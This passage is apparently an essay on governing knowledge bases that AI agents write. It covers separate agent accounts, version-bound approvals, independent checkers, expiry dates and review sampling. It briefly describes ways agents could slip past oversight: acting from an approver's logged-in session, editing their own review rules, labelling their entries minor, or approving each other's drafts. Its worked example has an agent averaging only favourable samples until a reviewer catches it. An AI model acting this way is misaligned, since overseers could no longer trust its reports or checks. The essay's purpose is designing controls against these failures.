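Agents need their own accounts, and only people should be able to use the accounts that approve important entries. At Bashi AI, Manji asked the two engineers how strongly they agreed that they knew whether a person or an agent had prepared a pull request from a colleague's account, and they answered 2 and 3 out of 5. Separate accounts don't help if the agent works on a computer where the approver is already logged in. The approver could instead confirm each decision on a phone that the agent can't reach. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), a design for company knowledge systems, reports that no platform in its comparison required a separate form of authentication for approvals. Two accounts should also count as one party if the same person directs both, which is why GitHub doesn't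 count a person's approval of work they asked Copilot to do.

An approval should cover one exact version of the text and its sources, and lapse when either changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code to an approved change just before it merges. This rule creates repetitive work. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI, 29 of them because someone had merged the latest main branch into the change. One engineer said that reapproving unchanged work took "close to zero effort". Software can save time by showing reviewers only what has changed, but it shouldn't decide which edits are too small to matter, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a claim.

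The decisive evidence must come from a source that the author didn't produce. Grokipedia broke this rule when it cited a conversation with Grok, and circular sourcing can hide the same problem. An agent may still analyse data if someone else can repeat the analysis from data that the agent couldn't alter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific workflows that need a person's consent before they submit a workflow or write to files that could change their own permissions, but they can edit the user's data folders without asking. This is convenient for work in progress, but a research record also needs a copy of the raw data that agents can't change.

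Authors must not be able to edit the rules for reviewing their work. Copilot's reviewer takes its instructions from the branch it is reviewing, so an author can change them. Anthropic's Code Review service instead reads its instructions from the base or default branch, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The power to overrule an objection needs similar protection. Projects can now use GitHub's recommended branch rules to limit who may dismiss a review (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). In ContextNest, agents should have no access to the governed-mode setting or the list of reviewers.

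Readers should be able to see when nobody has checked an entry. ContextNest hides drafts from agents. This is safe, but it would withhold a lot of useful information if reviewers fell months behind. An alternative is to label such entries "unchecked" and let agents use them as leads but not as grounds for action. An agent that copies an unchecked claim into a report must copy the label too. Checked entries should show whether a person or an agent checked them and, unlike Grokipedia's label, what the check covered and left out.

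Approvals should expire on a fixed date, and some events should end them sooner. Grokipedia's description of SpaceX as privately held became false when the shares began trading, so a stock market listing would have been a sensible trigger for a new check. The fixed date covers changes that nobody foresaw. Anyone should be able to challenge an entry at any time, and someone other than its author should decide the challenge. Whoever wants to keep the claim should have to support it, so that nobody has to prove, as Savage did, that an event never happened.

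Entries that could do more harm need stricter separation. Software can approve a repaired link, while a drug dose may need approval from two qualified people. *Context Kubernetes* lets an agent send an internal message once its user has confirmed it, but doesn't let an agent even request an employee's dismissal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Mistakes in a knowledge base can look more reversible than they are, because an editor can restore an old entry in seconds but can't undo the decisions people based on the wrong one. People should assign the categories in advance, as Dykstra recommends. Otherwise, an agent could choose its own level of review by classifying its entry as minor.

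### One claim from draft to correction

Suppose an agent maintains a laboratory's record of how well its materials last in storage. A technician asks it to write up a storage test on an enzyme, and it drafts the claim "The enzyme keeps 80% of its activity after six months at −20 °C". The draft cites the instrument's original file, which the agent can read but not change. The claim appears in the record at once, labeled "unchecked", so other agents can find it but can't use it to plan experiments.

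Ruth, a colleague who had no part in the test or the request, reviews the draft. She opens the instrument's file before reading the agent's explanation and finds measurements for twelve tubes. The agent had averaged only nine, excluding the other three as outliers. The nine average 80% and the three average 44%, so the average for all twelve is (9 × 80 + 3 × 44) / 12 = 71%. Ruth finds no sign that anything went wrong with the three tubes, so she rejects the draft. She doesn't correct it herself, because she would then be one of its authors.

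The agent submits a second version that gives 71% and mentions the spread between tubes. Ruth approves that version from an account that no agent can use. She notes that she recalculated the average from the original file but did not check the freezer's temperature. The approval lasts a year, or until the laboratory changes its supplier.

Four months later, another colleague, Omar, gets poor results with the enzyme and looks up the entry. Because of Ruth's note, he checks the freezer log, which shows that the freezer had warmed to −8 °C for three weeks during the test. He challenges the claim, and the record marks it as disputed. The agent can't remove that mark. The laboratory manager, who neither wrote nor approved the entry, reads the log and agrees with Omar.

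The agent then drafts a third version, stating that the enzyme kept 71% of its activity after six months in a freezer that warmed to −8 °C for three weeks, and that its stability at a constant −20 °C is unknown. The manager approves the draft. ContextNest keeps a log of which version each agent has read, and a similar log here shows that agents used the second version in two experiment plans. The owners of those plans get a warning. The second version stays in the history, along with the reason for replacing it.

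Ruth was independent and careful, but she still approved a misleading claim because the evidence she had was incomplete. The rules couldn't prevent that, but they made the mistake easier to find and limited how far it spread.

### More entries than people can check

Ruth's review might take ten minutes, which is manageable for a few entries a day. Suppose agents add 10,000 entries a day. Code review has already passed that volume. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR has reviewed more than 25,000 changes in a day. In the experiment on silent defects in agents' code, participants who found a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace, checking 10,000 entries would take 1,800 hours, or an eight-hour day for 225 people.

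The organisation could check a random sample instead. If 1% of entries contained an error, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen entries would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So if reviewers check 300 entries and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The check would take about 54 hours of work, or a day for seven people.

But with 10,000 new entries a day, an error rate of just under 1% still allows about 100 errors a day. If nobody corrected them, more than 36,000 could accumulate in a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about 10 errors a day, would require about 3,000 checks that find no errors.

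The calculation also assumes reviewers notice every error in the entries they check. Participants in the coding experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects. If reviewers caught the same share of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 would show only that the error rate was below about 2.5% (1% / 0.39), or roughly 250 errors a day.

Random sampling also gives little protection to a small group of important entries. If 50 of the 10,000 entries give drug doses, a 3% sample has about a 22% chance of including none of them (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The organisation should have people check all 50 and then sample the rest.

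When reviewers find an error, they should look for its cause. If an agent misread one column of a table, everything else it took from that column is suspect. The organisation should also decide in advance how it will respond to a bad sample, for instance by stopping the agent from adding entries if a sample of 300 contains three errors. Otherwise, people under pressure to publish can explain away a bad result.

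Expiry dates add to the checking workload. If every approval lasts a year, 10,000 old entries a day will need rechecking from the second year onwards, in addition to the new ones. Fixed dates therefore make most sense for claims that are likely to change, such as prices, or that could do serious harm. Other entries can be rechecked when an event triggers a review or someone challenges them.

An organisation can also leave an entry unchecked until somebody wants to rely on it. If people or agents use only 200 of each day's entries for decisions, five people could check those at the same pace. But someone who needs an answer immediately will be tempted to skip the check.

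The simplest way to reduce the work is to write fewer entries. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges at the software company rose from about 30 to 74 on its busiest weekdays as it adopted AI, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Honeycomb now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of keeping the number of incidents constant. That works less well for a knowledge base, where an error can spread for months before anyone notices. A daily limit for each agent, like the ones Meta sets for its runbooks, would force the people in charge to decide which entries they need.

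### Where the rules can fail

An approver with a separate identity may still make the same mistakes as the author. The more their mistakes overlap, the less the second check adds, as the joint-miss formula shows. It helps to have the checker work from the source before seeing the draft, as Ruth did. An AI checker could receive the instrument's file and the question "How much activity remained after six months?" Software could then compare its answer with the draft. But if the author and the checker both tend to drop outliers, both may answer 80%. An organisation can look for shared habits by collecting errors that other people have found and testing how many each checker catches.

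People who see too many approval requests may start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls "approval fatigue". Dykstra warns that a person without the time or evidence to judge the work becomes a "liability sink", who takes the blame for decisions they couldn't really make. At 10.8 minutes each, a person can check about 44 entries in eight hours, so someone who approves 400 a day is probably not checking them properly. The organisation could limit how many entries each person approves and mark the rest as unchecked.

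It is harder to tell whether people are paying attention to the entries they do check. Bashi AI's reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests once the team began working under its rule, up from 2.7%. As Manji points out, this shows that some reviewers objected, but not how closely anyone read. A more direct test is to put a few known errors in the queue and count how many each reviewer catches. The software must keep these errors out of the published record, and reviewers should know about the practice.

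Two agents could also keep publishing each other's drafts, and ContextNest's rule would not stop them if they had different names and reviewer rights. This would happen even without collusion if both were too easily persuaded by a neat explanation. All agents that one person or team controls should therefore count as a single party, and the system, rather than the draft's author, should choose the checker. For important entries, agents could be allowed to send drafts back but not to approve them. A mistaken agent would then delay good entries instead of letting bad ones through, though authors would need a person to appeal to.

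A small project may have no second person to check its entries. ContextNest's developers intend the mode without separate approval partly for stores with a single author, and SLSA's lower levels don't require a second person either. A lone maintainer can ask an AI model to check an entry in a fresh context, or reread it a week later, and either check may catch honest mistakes. Two small projects could also check each other's most important entries. This would give each project a second person and take a few hours a month.

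The maintainer can follow most of the other rules alone, including those on exact versions, outside sources and expiry dates, and can invite readers to challenge entries. Entries that nobody else has checked should carry the label "checked by the author". Opening a second account to meet the software's approval requirement would be worse than having no approval rule, because readers would think somebody else had checked the entries.
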